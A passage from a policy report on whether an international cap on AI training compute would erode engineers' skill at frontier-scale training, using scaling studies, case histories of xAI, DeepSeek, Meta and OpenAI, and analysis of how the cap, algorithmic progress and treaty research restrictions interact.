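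Optimisers are a more disputed case. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compares AdamW, the standard optimiser, with ten alternatives. To reach the same loss, AdamW needed 1.4 times as much training as the fastest alternative at 0.1 billion weights, but only 1.1 times as much at 1.2 billion. If data grows with model size, the larger model takes nearly 100 times as much compute to train. An engineer who had seen only the small-model result would expect to save substantial compute on a large run and might save almost none.

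Qiu and colleagues think poorly adjusted settings caused much of this decline. When they scaled the learning rate and weight decay correctly, three newer optimisers kept an advantage of about 1.4 times from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights, but it quickly vanished when the scaling was wrong. The two teams used different set-ups, so neither result settles the matter, and both tested only models far below frontier size. Muon, one of the newer optimisers, has since been used to train models with a trillion weights, which at least shows that it works at that scale.

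Low-precision arithmetic can also cause problems that do not show up in a proxy. When Yang and colleagues copied their proxy's settings to the GPT-3 model, they had numerical problems and frequent divergences, which they avoided only by switching to 32-bit numbers. Arithmetic with 32-bit numbers is slower, so the same fix would be expensive at frontier size.

In mixture-of-experts models, a common kind of sparse model, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If the router favours some experts, the others learn little and the chips that hold the busy ones delay the rest. In *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026), settings from small models kept the load balanced across experts as models grew. However, the experiments held the number of training tokens and the share of experts in use constant, and a frontier run would probably change at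 least the number of tokens. Zhou and colleagues found muP inadequate for models that were also mixtures of experts and were trained on far more data than their proxies.

### Gains that grow with scale

A method's value may itself depend on the size of the run. Suppose an old method's reducible loss falls as C^(−α) and a new method's as C^(−β), with β greater than α. The factor f by which the new method reduces the compute needed for a given loss is then

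f(C) = constant × C^(1 − α/β)

If α is 0.08 and β is 0.10, f grows as C^0.2. A new method that is slightly worse at the cap, with f = 0.8, would save a factor of 1.3 in compute at 10 times the cap, 2.0 at 100 times and 3.2 at 1,000 times. Researchers who tested it only at the cap would discard it, but more careful ones would test it at several smaller sizes and notice that it was catching up.

Gundlach and colleagues looked for such effects in the history of language models. They compared Transformers with LSTMs, the networks that most language models used before 2017, in models of at most 29 million weights. LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as Transformers to reach a modest loss and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The researchers extended the curves to 2023 compute budgets and estimated that all the methods they studied together improved compute efficiency by a factor of about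 3,360. The move to Transformers accounts for a factor of 352, and the change from Kaplan's to Hoffmann's scaling rule for a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the two make up 88% of the total gain. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be only about twentyfold.

The extrapolation spans several orders of magnitude, and no one trains LSTMs at frontier size to check it. The two steps kept their majority share when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the exponents by 25%. By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) fitted statistical models to published results and found negligible changes in the exponents. The main estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes that algorithmic gains are the same at every scale, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats that assumption as refuted. The experiments by Gundlach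 and colleagues are more direct evidence than a fit to published results, but they used tiny models.

When they removed four improvements made to the Transformer since 2017, the exponent barely changed, so those improvements were worth about the same at every size they tested. Engineers under a cap would therefore have been able to judge them well from small runs. The risk is that engineers will miss rare changes of architecture or scaling rule, which matter most and are the hardest to recognise early. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could hinder the discovery of such changes as well as their use. Barnett's count of innovations does not rule this out, because only some of the papers he counted report large-scale tests of their methods.

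### Three kinds of skill

Nearly all of these studies test methods rather than people. The table shows what they imply for three skills. For cluster operations, the gap is measured in the number of chips working together, because a FLOP cap does not fix that number.

| Skill | Gap of about 10 | Gap of about 100 | Gap of about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing a recipe | Direct tests: the fitted learning rate of Zhou and colleagues worked well | Direct but mixed: muP worked in a GPT-3 model 168 times larger than its proxy, while studies of optimisers disagree | Partial: muP settings worked across a wider range in very shallow models; use at the frontier is an extrapolation |
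| Operating a large system | Known failures: layouts and storage that worked on a few servers became too slow on dozens or more | Known failures: Meta's network start-up broke down only beyond tens of thousands of chips | Extrapolation: more such failures are likely |
| Judging a run in trouble | Partial: Wortsman and colleagues predicted one divergence at the next model size up | Extrapolation from smaller and larger gaps | Partial: known instabilities look alike in models a thousandfold apart in size, all of them small |

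Existing methods for designing training recipes can already cross the gap that a cap of 10^26 FLOP would leave between permitted runs and frontier runs. With a cap of 10^24, a team could still prepare a plausible recipe, but it would be wise to test it at one or two intermediate sizes before a full run. Yang and colleagues showed that a single set of hyperparameters can work across a very wide range of model widths. They increased the width of a four-layer model from 256 to 32,768, which multiplies the hidden weights by about 16,000, and the wider models learned as well or better almost throughout. This evidence is encouraging but indirect, because a frontier model has many more layers and trains on far more data.

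Operating skill carries over less well, because many faults appear only on large clusters. Engineers can still use a small cluster to practise the general approach of measuring each part, isolating the slow one and changing one thing at a time. This practice probably helps them with faults they have never seen, though small tests did not reveal the layout and storage problems in the table to engineers at ByteDance and Lablup.

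Engineers draw partly on recipe knowledge to judge a run. *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* found that, with correctly scaled settings, the early loss curves of larger models match the small model's. An engineer could use the small run as a reference and investigate if the large one strayed from it. Yang and colleagues suggest a similar check under muP, where a wider model that learns more slowly than a narrow one probably contains a mistake. Both checks take little compute, and engineers could practise them under any of the proposed caps. They are most useful early in a run, when stopping wastes the least compute.

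Decisions later in a run are harder. Wen and colleagues found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse as the learning rate falls towards the end of training, so someone who compared them halfway might abandon the better one. In *Weight Scale Rebalancing*, the test accuracy of the poorly learning muP model stalled mid-run, then recovered as the learning rate fell. An engineer who has watched many complete runs, even small ones, is less likely to be misled by either pattern. But mistakes in small runs cost far less than mistakes at the frontier, and people may judge the same curve differently when hundreds of millions of dollars depend on it.

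## How quickly have teams moved from smaller runs to frontier scale?

Experiments on scaling mostly test methods, so the best evidence on how quickly people adapt to a larger training run comes from companies that have tried one. Four companies have enough public information to compare, and their results differ widely. xAI raised its training compute about fifteenfold in six months. Meta had one of the most experienced teams in the world, yet it gave up on a model that needed only about 40% more compute than its previous largest model.

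Most of the compute figures in the table are Epoch AI estimates from mid-2025. For DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the figure is six FLOP multiplied by the number of active weights and the number of training tokens.

| Step | Training compute (FLOP) | Increase | Chips | Release dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: Grok 2 to Grok 3 | 3.0×10^25 to 4.6×10^26 | 15 times | 8,000 to at least 100,000 | August 2024 to February 2025 |
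| DeepSeek: V2 to V3 | 1.0×10^24 to 3.3×10^24 | 3 times | 2,048 for V3 | May to December 2024 |
| DeepSeek: V3 to V4-Pro | 3.3×10^24 to 9.7×10^24 | 3 times | 2,048 for V3 | December 2024 to April 2026 |
| Meta: Llama 3.1 to Llama 4 Behemoth | 3.8×10^25 to 5.2×10^25 | 1.4 times | 16,384 to about 32,000 | July 2024; Behemoth never released |
| OpenAI: GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 | 2.1×10^25 to between 6×10^25 and 2×10^26 | 3 to 10 times | 25,000 A100s to perhaps 40,000–100,000 H100s | March 2023 to February 2025 |

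The range for GPT-4.5 is wide because OpenAI has not published the model's compute. Epoch's table gives 6.4×10^25 FLOP. Epoch appears to have inferred this figure from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Its separate estimates of the chips and training time imply at least 1.2×10^26 FLOP. The top of the range assumes that OpenAI met its goal of ten times GPT-4's compute.

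### xAI

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other leading laboratories, who had already trained many models. One of them, Greg Yang, had led the work on muP, the rules for copying settings from small models to large ones.

xAI trained Grok 2 on only 8,000 chips, according to R&D World. Meanwhile it was turning a disused factory in Memphis into a much larger cluster called Colossus. Fortune (2024) quoted Musk's announcement in early September 2024 that 100,000 H100s had come online after 122 days of work. Another 92 days doubled the number of chips. The site drew an estimated 250 megawatts, and xAI used Tesla battery packs to buffer the load. Its engineers could hardly have practised for this on Grok 2, since 8,000 H100s draw less than six megawatts.

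xAI had finished pretraining Grok 3 by January 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the model took 4.6×10^26 FLOP. At the speed per chip that Meta achieved with Llama 3, 100,000 H100s would need 133 days for that, which is about all the time xAI had. Either the new cluster ran well almost from the start or the estimate is too high. xAI has publicly given Grok 3's compute as either ten or fifteen times Grok 2's. Ten times would be 3×10^26 FLOP, which would take 87 days at the same speed. Both totals exceed 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI lists Grok 3 as the first model to pass that level.

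There is less evidence that xAI used its compute efficiently. Its next model, Grok 4, trained on more data than any earlier model but was not much better than smaller competitors. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University told Transformer that xAI had tried to "brute force" its way to a result. A company with enough money and chips can apparently reach frontier scale before it has the best methods.

### DeepSeek

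DeepSeek is the closest example of a strong team working under a cap, because all its known models would fit below 10^25 FLOP. It grew out of a Chinese hedge fund that already ran its own clusters. By 2026 it had enough research and engineering staff for nearly 300 of them to sign the V4 report, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026).

The step to DeepSeek-V3 went smoothly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reports that the run took 56 days on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That was about an eighth as many chips as Meta used for Llama 3. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey of language models, calls the training "remarkably stable" and puts its cost at about $5.5 million.

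The next threefold step was harder. DeepSeek's report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes "notable instability challenges". The loss kept spiking, and returning to an earlier checkpoint helped only temporarily. The engineers traced the spikes to extreme values in the model's expert layers, which the router seemed to make worse.

DeepSeek found two remedies. One was to clamp some of the numbers inside each expert, for example by keeping one set between −10 and 10. The other was to have the router choose experts using the model's weights from some steps earlier, which broke the cycle between routing and extreme values. The second remedy adds about 20% to the running time, so the software uses it only when it detects a spike. It then goes back a short way, switches the remedy on for a while and returns to normal training. DeepSeek says both remedies work but it does not fully understand why.

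Size may not have caused the trouble, because DeepSeek also clamped the values in V4-Flash, a smaller model that took about 2.5×10^24 FLOP, less than V3. The company had also changed the attention design, the optimiser and the connections between layers between V3 and V4. The 16 months between the two releases are a poor measure of how long the engineers needed to adapt, since research plans and chip supply also affected the timing.

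Still, DeepSeek's experienced team met a serious problem on a run only three times larger than its last, and solved it by improvising. A team that had worked under a cap of 10^25 FLOP would need to increase its compute fiftyfold to match Grok 4, which amounts to between three and four threefold increases in a row. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would also limit improvisation. It allows engineers to use only approved techniques, so DeepSeek might have had to stop and wait for permission to change its router.

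### Llama 4 Behemoth

Meta's engineers had constant practice at large runs. They released the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 in July 2024. Behemoth, the largest model in the next family, had two trillion weights and used 288 billion of them for each token. Meta trained it on about 32,000 chips and more than 30 trillion tokens, according to *Llama 4*, a page of notes by the supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood.

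Meta first planned to release Behemoth in April 2025, then June, then "fall or later" (Nusca, 2025, *Why Meta reportedly delayed its Behemoth AI model rollout*). Engineers were struggling to improve its capabilities. Capital Brief's *Meta delays latest AI model Behemoth, says WSJ* adds that training problems had hurt the model's performance and that staff questioned whether it was enough of an advance to release. Lockwood writes that Meta eventually dropped Behemoth because it performed poorly.

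Meta's difficulty with Llama 4 probably came more from the change of design than from the number of chips. Wolfe's *Llama 4* quotes Meta as saying that the Llama 4 models were its first to use a mixture of experts, so its engineers had to learn a new kind of model while doubling the size of the cluster. Salpekar and colleagues reported that a Meta job on about 32,000 chips had fewer interruptions per chip-hour than Llama 3.

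Teams returning from a long pause would likewise be testing two things in their first frontier run, the new designs they had spent years developing on small models and their own ability to work at that scale. They could reduce the risk by first repeating an old design at full size, but this would take a large run and produce an outdated model.

### GPT-4.5

OpenAI prepared for GPT-4.5 much more thoroughly than xAI's rapid step would suggest was necessary. Team members described the project to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in a conversation the company published in April 2025. Notes in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5* record that work began about two years before release and about a year before the main run. The team did several very large trial runs, and the model's designers worked closely with those building the computing system for six to nine months before launch.

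They still started the main run with many problems unsolved. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the software used for GPT-4 could not have trained GPT-4.5 without changes. He said the old software was "at the edge of what we could keep up with", according to a transcript Lockwood quotes in *GPT 4.5*. No single cluster was large enough, so OpenAI had to spread the run over several. Failures were frequent early on because the hardware was new. The team's status tracker at first showed an estimate of two years for the run. Engineers sped up the run while it was under way, and the estimate fell to a practical length.

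The cause of a fault can be hard to find. In one case, the run crashed occasionally, perhaps once every hundred or thousand steps, and engineers also saw several other symptoms that looked unrelated. When they voted on the likely cause, the correct explanation got the fewest votes. It was a bug in a simple addition function in PyTorch, a widely used open-source library, in a code path that most users never reach. Fixing it removed all the symptoms. A cap of 10^24 FLOP allows a drill of about 500 steps on 100,000 chips. At the rates the team mentioned, such a drill would crash between 0.5 and 5 times on average, few enough that a team could easily dismiss the crashes as hardware faults.

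The team also reported that when a measurement looked very bad, it turned out to be harmless about half the time. Stopping every time would have wasted a great deal of time, but ignoring every such measurement would have let real faults through. A team that had not watched a large run in years would probably make both mistakes more often.

OpenAI finished the model and regarded it as a technical success. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that the model proved scaling could continue. But its price per input token was 15 times that of GPT-4o. By April 2025 OpenAI had scheduled it for removal, as *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives* reports. The commercial disappointment is weak evidence about the engineers' skill at running the job.

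### Repeating a run is easier than reaching a new scale

In the same conversation, Altman asked how small a team could now retrain GPT-4 from scratch. Alex Paino, who had worked on training GPT-4.5, guessed it would take perhaps five to ten people. GPT-4.5 had taken "hundreds of people" and almost all of OpenAI's effort, according to Deciphr AI's notes. According to the notes, the difference came from experience and better systems.

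The guess is untested but plausible. At the speed per chip that Meta achieved with Llama 3, 100,000 H100s could perform GPT-4's 2.1×10^25 FLOP in about six days. By then OpenAI had also built software for a run several times larger, and it knew which design and settings would work. Much of the effort in reaching a new scale goes into finding faults for the first time, and once a fault in PyTorch is fixed, later runs don't have to find it again.

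This implies that after a cap is lifted, returning to the old frontier would be much easier than going beyond it, because engineers could follow records of runs that had succeeded. They would face the harder, exploratory work only once they passed the largest run from before the cap.

But Paino was describing people who had just trained a larger model. After years under a cap, a company might still have all the code and records but nobody who had used them. The code would need changes to run on newer chips, and each change could introduce faults. The records would also be less useful to people who had never seen a large run, because engineers seldom write down why they ignored a worrying measurement.

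The effect of losing staff depends on how widely the team has shared its knowledge. Suppose 15% of the people with frontier experience leave the field each year. After five years 44% would remain, so a group of 300 would still have about 133, and finding five to ten of them would be easy. If the work instead depended on eight people who each knew something nobody else did, the chance that all eight were still available would be less than 1 in 600. The 15% rate is an assumption, but the difference between the two cases would be large at any realistic rate. A laboratory that wanted to keep the ability could have several people learn each part of the work before a pause began.

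The four companies offer no direct evidence on this point. None of them stopped large-scale training for years and then went back to it.

### How much did these teams depend on others?

All four companies moved to frontier scale while others were also training at that scale, and this helped them in ways that a long global cap would reduce or remove.

xAI gained the most from hiring. It reached the frontier within two years of its founding because other companies had already taught its staff how to train large models. In the first year or two of a cap, a new company could do the same. Later it would find fewer people with recent experience, and eventually none whose experience was recent at all.

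Suppliers also did some of the work. According to Lockwood, Nvidia described Colossus as "built by xAI and NVIDIA", and training began 19 days after the first rack of equipment arrived. Lockwood was unsure what part the server makers Supermicro and Dell had played. Kennedy's *Inside the 100K GPU xAI Colossus Cluster*, which Supermicro sponsored, credits Supermicro with helping to build the site. Suppliers would keep much of this skill under a cap on FLOP alone, because customers would still want large clusters to run finished models. They would lose it under a hardware cap or a ban on making the chips.

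Published work also helped. DeepSeek took its clamping method from earlier publications and released its own two remedies so that others could study them. Old papers would remain available during a pause, but there would be no new ones about what goes wrong at frontier scale. If the pause included a research ban like the one that Scher and colleagues propose, even papers about smaller models would become scarce.

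An active frontier also helps a follower avoid some bad choices. When xAI built Colossus, it knew that large language models kept improving at least up to GPT-4's size and that H100s could train them. OpenAI had less to copy when it trained GPT-4.5, which may be partly why it needed two years. A team coming out of a global pause would know as much about the old frontier as xAI did, but would have to work out for itself how to go beyond it.

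Because of this help, these cases probably make a return to frontier scale look faster than it would be after a long cap. Companies also rarely announce large runs that fail, which biases the sample in the same direction. Competition biases it in the opposite direction. Meta and DeepSeek changed their designs as they scaled up, and OpenAI began before it had solved known problems. A team with more time could change one thing at a time and might have fewer failures.

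For a cap of 10^26 FLOP, the scale gap is a factor of roughly 5 to 13. This is close to the steps xAI and OpenAI took, so their cases are a reasonable guide. They suggest that a team in good practice might need six months to two years to reach frontier scale, including time to build the cluster and prepare the model. For a cap of 10^24, the gap is a factor of 500 or more, and no company has made a single step that large. xAI's first two years show only that experienced people with plenty of money and suppliers ready to help can build up to the frontier that quickly.

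### Could AI systems replace lost practice?

OpenAI did most of its work on GPT-4.5 before AI systems could write much of a lab's software. Engineers returning to frontier scale now would have more help from AI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was asked on the Farnam Street podcast how much of the company's code AI now writes, and he answered that "it's hard to know what percent is not".

This is an executive's impression of his own company's products, and it does not measure how well the code works. Even a precise share would not show who decided what to write, checked the results or chose to stop a run. An engineer could write almost no code and still make every decision that required experience.

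AI systems would probably help most with problems that take a lot of reading. To find the fault in PyTorch, for example, engineers had to search rarely used code for a cause that most of them thought unlikely. A system that could read all of the code and compare it with the crash records might have found the error sooner. It could also watch thousands of servers for signs that one was slowing down, though conventional software already does much of this monitoring.

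Judging whether an odd measurement matters is harder to hand over to an AI system. The GPT-4.5 team compared it to "reading tea leaves". A company could train a system on the records of its past runs, including what each warning turned out to mean, and the system would not lose that knowledge during a pause. It would be less reliable on faults that had never occurred. When DeepSeek's loss kept spiking, the team had to try remedies on a model that had the problem. An AI system might suggest better remedies, but it would still need a large enough run to test them on.

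Nobody has publicly shown that AI systems can bring an out-of-practice team back to frontier scale. They would probably shorten relearning somewhat, but it would be unwise to base an agreement on a particular figure. How much they helped would also depend on which models remained in use. An agreement that kept the strongest existing models available would preserve some expertise whatever the height of the cap, while one that destroyed their weights would make teams rely more on human memory. Engineers who used AI to handle routine faults during the pause might lose their own skills faster because they would have fewer chances to practise.

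Violators would get the same help from AI. If it cut their relearning time from six months to two, a government that planned to respond with sanctions would have four fewer months to act.

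## How does the permitted share change as a pause goes on?

The time a team needs to relearn frontier work depends partly on the size of the run it has to manage, which can change during a pause even if the cap does not. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and faster chips reduce the number of chips needed for a legal run. Governments may also lower the cap to offset better algorithms or raise it as safety improves.

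### Two runs to measure against

Engineers who hope to resume frontier work will compare their legal runs with the last frontier run before the pause, whose size never changes. If that run used 5×10^26 FLOP, the scale gap under a cap of 10^24 FLOP is still 500 after ten years.

A violator needs only the smallest run that reaches the forbidden capability. If the compute required falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years

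run needed = F ÷ g^t

where F is the compute needed at the start. Nobody knows F, but suppose it is 10^27 FLOP. If g is 3, the run needed after three years is 3.7×10^25 FLOP, about the size of Meta's Llama 3 run. If g is 10, it is 10^24 FLOP, which a cap of 10^24 would only just forbid. Engineers who had spent three years on the largest legal runs would then have nothing to relearn. At the threefold rate, reaching that point takes 6.3 years. Fading skills therefore delay a violator only while the run it needs is well above the runs it may legally practise.

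### How fast does the compute requirement fall?

Published estimates of g mostly lie between about 3 and 60. The low figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which covered 231 models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the pretraining compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed fell by a factor of 2.7 each year, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3.

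Other methods give similar numbers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 3.2-fold annual fall in the price of running open models that reach a fixed score on a science test, after allowing for cheaper hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* reports a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The price of running a model and the compute needed to train it can fall at different rates, so the agreement is weaker support than it looks.

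The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which used models from 2023 to 2025 and included post-training. For each capability level, it drew a line through the models that had each reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold a year on an average weighted by the author's judgement. A few models drive the steepest lines, but three capability levels without those models still showed falls of 17- to 26-fold a year. The author expected a fall of about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

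Part of the difference is that MIRI measured catch-up, the compute needed to match a capability that another model already has. A developer who is catching up can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with about 3% of the teacher's training compute. If the strongest old models stayed in use during a pause, legal developers could distill them and might approach the old frontier quickly. A violator trying to go beyond that frontier would have no stronger model to copy, so the catch-up rate probably overstates how fast the training compute a violator needs would fall.

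The data are also limited. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho explains that researchers often lack compute figures for the best models and that tests soon become too easy to track progress. Trends fitted to a handful of models sometimes give absurd rates of progress, such as 30,000-fold a year. One of Ho's own papers assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic argued that this could have made progress look up to nine times too fast. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold.

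#### Would a cap slow this progress?

All these rates come from years when training runs were growing quickly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that this growth may explain most of the measured progress, because the most valuable changes, such as the Transformer, save more compute at larger scales. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* calculates that changes that help equally at every scale improved efficiency only about 2.6-fold from 2012 to 2023, or 9% a year. If that rate held under a fixed cap, the compute requirement would fall by less than a quarter in three years.

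Planning on such a slow rate would be risky. The experiments behind it used small models and left out improvements in training data, which Ho considers a large part of recent progress. Capabilities also kept improving in 2025, even though training compute grew little. A fixed cap would probably slow progress, but nobody knows by how much.

### Capability can catch up while the cluster stays small

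Researchers call the product of training compute and the gain from better methods "effective compute". Under a fixed cap C it grows as

effective compute = C × g^t

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a run of 10^24 FLOP would match the effective compute of a 5×10^26 FLOP run after 5.7 years. It would take 2.7 years at tenfold a year and 1.5 years at 60-fold. Models trained under the cap might then be as good as the best ones from before the pause. But each run would still use only 10^24 FLOP, which 129 H100s can perform in 90 days, and its engineers would be no better prepared to work with a network of 100,000 chips.

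Recipe skills would stay in practice much better, since the people who design models and choose data would have produced the improvement. Governments should therefore not judge a country's readiness to resume by the quality of its permitted models. That quality would also be hard to forecast. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found that models trained with a fixed amount of compute improved by a median of 0.4 units a year on its capability scale, but the estimates ranged from 0.1 to 1.6.

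### Faster chips make legal clusters smaller

If chips become twice as fast while the cap and the length of the run stay the same, a legal run needs half as many. A 90-day run of 10^24 FLOP would then need 64 chips instead of 129. With chips four times as fast, it would need 32, which fit in four servers, while a 90-day run at a cap of 10^26 FLOP would still need about 3,200.

A team could instead keep all 129 chips and finish in half the time. Either way, the run takes half as many chip-hours. If faults per chip-hour stay the same, a run of 10^24 FLOP on chips twice as fast would have two or three interruptions instead of five or six.

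Cheaper computing would also let more teams practise at this size. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that operations per dollar improve about 1.3-fold a year. Over three years, that would cut the cost of a 10^24 run from MIRI's figure of $1 million to about $450,000. More people would then learn to run a small cluster, but not a large one.

Better hardware and better algorithms also reduce a violator's costs. If hardware improvements cut the cost of a training run 1.3-fold a year and algorithmic improvements cut it a further threefold, a run that cost $500 million at the start of a pause would cost about $8 million three years later.

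The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would slow improvements in hardware. It restricts research into more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them, and lets its governing council limit how many AI chips are made each year. Legal clusters would still shrink as owners replaced old chips with the best existing design, but after that the shrinking should mostly stop. Under an agreement that capped only FLOP, clusters could keep shrinking as chip designs improved.

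### Lowering the cap to hold capability constant

To keep legal models from improving, a government would have to lower the cap as fast as algorithms improved. The table starts with a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Its last column shows how long 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft treaty leaves unmonitored, would need to reach the cap as it stands after three years.

| Annual fall in compute needed | Cap after 1 year | Cap after 2 years | Cap after 3 years | Time on 16 H100s |
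|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3×10^23 | 1.1×10^23 | 3.7×10^22 | 27 days |
| 10-fold | 10^23 | 10^22 | 10^21 | 17 hours |
| 60-fold | 1.7×10^22 | 2.8×10^20 | 4.6×10^18 | 5 minutes |

At 3.7×10^22 FLOP, a 90-day run needs only five H100s. Under Meta's scaling law, the best model size is about 15 billion weights. Together with the optimiser state, these fill three chips, so engineers would still have to split the model, but only within one server. At the Llama 3 fault rate, about four runs in five would finish without an interruption. Storage, networking and recovery would no longer be serious problems, and engineers would get almost no practice at running clusters.

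At 10^21 FLOP, one H100 finishes a run in 12 days. The best model has about 3 billion weights and fits on that chip, so engineers would not have to split it. They could still test data, optimisers and small design changes. Many of the methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 began with experiments this small, but nobody could confirm that a new method works even at the scale of an ordinary 2023 model.

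A cap as low as 10^21 FLOP would also be very hard to enforce. It is below the 10^22 FLOP threshold at which monitoring of training runs begins under the draft treaty, and an uninspected cluster could exceed it overnight. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, with threefold annual progress, the minimum size of cluster that inspectors must monitor would also fall threefold a year. If that minimum started at 16 H100s, it would be less than one H100 after three years.

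Lowering the cap keeps a violator's run far larger than the legal ones. If a forbidden capability needs 1,000 times the cap at the start, it still needs 1,000 times the cap later, because the cap and the compute the capability needs fall at the same rate. In the threefold case, after three years the violator needs about 4,800 H100s for 90 days, but its engineers have recently worked with five. Under a fixed cap, they would have worked with 129.

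A regulator could easily lower the cap too far by relying on a rate of compute savings measured on frontier models. If methods save less compute in small runs than in large ones, that rate will be too high for models trained at the cap. The draft treaty lets its technical body test legal models and adjust the thresholds. These tests should give a better estimate, but only after the models exist.

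### Raising the cap in steps

A cap could also rise as the parties met agreed safety conditions. Three tenfold steps would take it from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, and the number of chips needed for a 90-day run would rise from 129 to 1,290, then 12,900, then 129,000. Engineers would work at each size before moving to the next, so they would encounter the faults of large clusters a few at a time. Recipe methods also have the best direct support across tenfold gaps.

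The later the first step comes, the fewer experienced staff will be left to take it. Scher and colleagues list possible conditions for lifting restrictions, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored project for further development. They think the halt could last decades. At the 15% annual loss of experienced staff assumed earlier, only a fifth would remain after ten years, and most of those who took the first step would be new to the work.

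If algorithms had kept improving during the pause, each step would also raise capability by more than the increase in FLOP alone. After three years of threefold annual progress, a tenfold increase in the cap would give 270 times the original effective compute, compared with ten times if algorithms had not improved. A cautious government might then refuse the increase, leaving engineers with capable models but little experience with clusters. MIRI adds that scaling laws might support solid predictions once a halt had frozen algorithms and data. Negotiators could then estimate what each step would allow before agreeing to it.

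### Research restrictions and approved methods

The draft treaty is meant to stop algorithmic progress directly. It restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with research into training across many separate sites. Where such research is prohibited, nobody may fund, publish or teach it. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal.

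MIRI expects the treaty's list of approved methods for monitored runs to contain only algorithms that existed before the agreement. The treaty counts model designs, optimisers, data preparation and layouts for dividing a model among chips as methods. An engineer could presumably choose among known layouts, but could not invent a new one when those ran slowly. Engineers on legal runs would therefore learn to carry out established recipes and recover from familiar faults, but would get little practice at solving problems that existing methods cannot fix.

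Verification rules could reduce practice further. Training needs much faster links between chips than inference does, so the treaty's technical body may limit the speed of those links to make secret training impractical. A company with 100,000 chips serving customers could then no longer use them to practice training, even for a few hours.

Yet these restrictions might preserve more practice than they destroy. If they worked, the cap could stay at 10^24 instead of falling to 10^21 in three years, and teams could keep using a hundred chips or more. Old recipes and records would also stay relevant, and a team that resumed frontier work would have fewer untested designs to try. People who want to preserve skills therefore have some reason to support a research ban, even though it makes each run less instructive.

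### What if the restrictions fail?

Research is harder to monitor than chips. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, expects governments to need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months, but describes several ways such limits could fail. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate. A state might keep inspectors out of its classified programmes, so other states could not confirm that it was complying. AI systems that can do research would make rules aimed at human researchers much less effective. But few people can advance the frontier, so a government would find it hard to recruit many of them secretly.

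Barnett treats failed research restrictions as one of four ways a compute threshold can erode. Another is ordinary algorithmic progress, which first forces governments to lower the threshold and then lets violators train dangerous models on clusters too small to monitor. If a single consumer graphics card were eventually enough to train such a model, compute limits would probably be unworkable. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse because published methods remain known.

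A third route is new approaches to AI, which could suddenly lower the compute needed. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone lowered it 7.2-fold, equal to about two years of average progress. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it run longer on each problem, which requires no practice in training models.

The fourth route is distributed training, in which a developer spreads one large run over many small sites. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or having internet providers look for suspicious traffic, though a competent violator might evade the providers. Each site would resemble a small legal cluster, so practice under a low cap would help this violator more than it would help one using a single large data centre. The violator's engineers would still have to learn to coordinate the sites over slow links.

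Barnett does not estimate how likely any of these failures is. He works at MIRI and helped write the draft treaty, so his paper is not an independent check on its design, but the mechanisms he describes do not depend on support for the treaty. A partial failure could be worse for compliant countries than open progress. If one country secretly improved its methods threefold a year, after three years it would need 4,800 H100s for a 90-day run, while rivals using the old methods would need 129,000 for the same run.

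## What happened to skills under arms treaties that set numerical limits?

Nobody has enforced a training-compute cap, so there is no direct record of how one affects a workforce. The nearest evidence comes from three arms agreements that let countries keep working on a dangerous technology up to a numerical limit: 150 kilotons for nuclear tests, 150 kilometres for Iraq's missiles and 3.67% enrichment for Iran's uranium. The limits determined how much practice stayed legal, although other rules often mattered as much.

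### Nuclear tests of up to 150 kilotons

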